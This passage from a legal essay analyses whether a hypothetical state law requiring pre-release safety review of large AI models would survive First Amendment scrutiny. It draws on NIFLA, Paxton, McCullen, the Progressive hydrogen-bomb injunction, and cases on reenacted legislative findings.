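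*NIFLA* poses a risk to both versions of the duty. Thomas held that the unlicensed centers' notice would fail even the easy test, because California hadn't shown it addressed a real harm. He also criticized the state for imposing it on a "curiously narrow subset of speakers". The handful of developers above a compute threshold is also a narrow subset, and the state would need evidence that their models differ from others. Thomas said the Court wasn't questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", but safety frameworks for AI models are too new to qualify.

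### The pathogen findings under each test

Classification probably matters most for the original ban on release. Suppose one judge applies strict scrutiny to the ban with the pathogen record, while another accepts one of the state's arguments and applies intermediate scrutiny.

Both judges would agree that preventing an epidemic is important enough. Even under intermediate scrutiny, which requires an interest "unrelated to the suppression of free speech", the developer would object that an interest in keeping people from learning something seems closely related to suppressing speech. The state could reply that in *Paxton* the Supreme Court accepted Texas's interest in shielding children from sexual content, even though that interest concerned what children would see.

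Under intermediate scrutiny, the legislature may draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, such as Anthropic's assessment of the biological risk from Claude Opus 5. A judge applying strict scrutiny would give less weight to the legislature's view of a disputed scientific question, as the Court did in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) when it refused to defer to California on conflicting studies of violent video games. The developer would stress that the evidence doesn't show the danger begins near $10^{26}$ operations.

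The threshold also covers models that pose no biological danger, such as a large model trained without any text about viruses. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it didn't exempt these models. Under intermediate scrutiny, it could argue that the review delays a harmless model by only a few weeks, which is a good argument if the review is that short.

The threshold misses small models that may be dangerous, such as one trained on viral DNA. LawAI, a research institute, warned California's working group that a fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at once. Such gaps matter less under intermediate scrutiny, as Justice Thomas repeated in *Paxton*.

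But *NIFLA* shows that a law can still fail that test because of a gap in its coverage. California said it wanted to inform poor women about its services, yet it excluded most of its nearly 1,000 community clinics without explanation. Thomas thought this cast doubt on whether the state was really pursuing that goal. A state that leaves out small biological models therefore needs to explain why, for example by saying that it is concerned about chatbots that coach amateurs.

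Less restrictive alternatives would probably decide the case under strict scrutiny. The state could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would restrict no speech. It could exempt models whose developers had filtered their training data, or require only that models refuse a short list of requests. The last two alternatives would name a subject, but that wouldn't raise the level of scrutiny for a law already under strict scrutiny. Even under intermediate scrutiny, *McCullen* requires the state to show that measures burdening substantially less speech wouldn't work, so it would still have to address DNA screening.

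The ban would very probably fail strict scrutiny. Thomas wrote in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny is fatal "absent truly extraordinary circumstances" and that in free speech cases the Court had found it satisfied only once, in *Humanitarian Law Project*. An epidemic would be extraordinary, but a state can't expect the deference that the federal government received in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The result under intermediate scrutiny is hard to predict. A quick review with published tests might survive, but the statute as written, with no deadline, probably wouldn't.

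### The hydrogen bomb article

The best reason to doubt that prediction about strict scrutiny is a case in which a judge restrained speech about a weapon. In early 1979 a freelance writer named Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The government sued under a federal statute that restricts data on atomic weapon design, seeking to stop the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

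The magazine said that Morland's information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren found that some of it was, but that no public source put the concepts together correctly. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that wouldn't work, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and that nobody noticed for about a year.

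He then compared the possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war, which no court could undo. He called this the "disparity of risk" and issued the injunction.

A state could make nearly the same argument about engineered pathogens. A model that explains why an experiment keeps failing also helps people avoid blind alleys, perhaps by combining facts that anyone could find separately. The judge mentioned a scientists' group's warning that genetic engineering might someday raise the same problem.

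The case is still a weak precedent for the model statute. The judge had a particular article and affidavits from experts who had read it, and the government wanted to delete only certain passages. The model statute stops a company from releasing anything until an office is satisfied, even if nobody has found a dangerous answer. The judge also relied on a federal law that described the restricted information, while the model statute is drafted to avoid describing any. And almost any burden on speech looks small compared with the end of the world, so his reasoning about risk has no obvious limit.

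No higher court reviewed that reasoning. Other publications printed the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The outcome also suggests that a state may accomplish little by stopping one model if a developer elsewhere has already released a similar one.

### Rewriting the findings

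Suppose a court strikes down the law because of its pathogen findings, and the next year the legislature reenacts the same operative sentence with findings only about agents.

One view is that this cures the defect. If *Reed* makes the justification part of the test, a new justification should produce a new result. The change also burdens the state, which now has to prove, without mentioning pandemics, that agents are dangerous and that the threshold fits that danger. Legislators can learn from losing a case, and *Abbott v. Perez* (2018) suggests that courts shouldn't assume they acted in bad faith. In that case, about voting districts in Texas, the Supreme Court said that an earlier legislature's discrimination didn't shift the burden of proof to the state when a later legislature adopted a new plan.

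The other view is that rewriting the findings only hides the legislature's reason. The same companies have the same duty, and the legislators who feared pathogens last year presumably still do. In *Paxton*, Thomas said that intermediate scrutiny helps keep legislatures from using "ostensibly legitimate purposes to disguise efforts to suppress fundamental rights". In *McCreary County v. ACLU* (2005), a case about religion, two Kentucky counties posted the Ten Commandments in their courthouses and changed the displays twice after being sued. The Supreme Court looked at the earlier versions and didn't believe the counties' new explanation. A developer would ask a court to read the second set of findings in light of the first.

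Each view is right about some cases, and the office's tests would usually show which one applies. If examiners still ask models how to grow viruses, the new findings don't describe what the law does, and a court should give them little weight. If examiners test only whether agents can break into networks, the law has changed in substance, even though its main sentence is the same. But then the office would have to approve a model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen, as long as it was poor at breaking into networks, and the legislature would have given up the protection it originally wanted.
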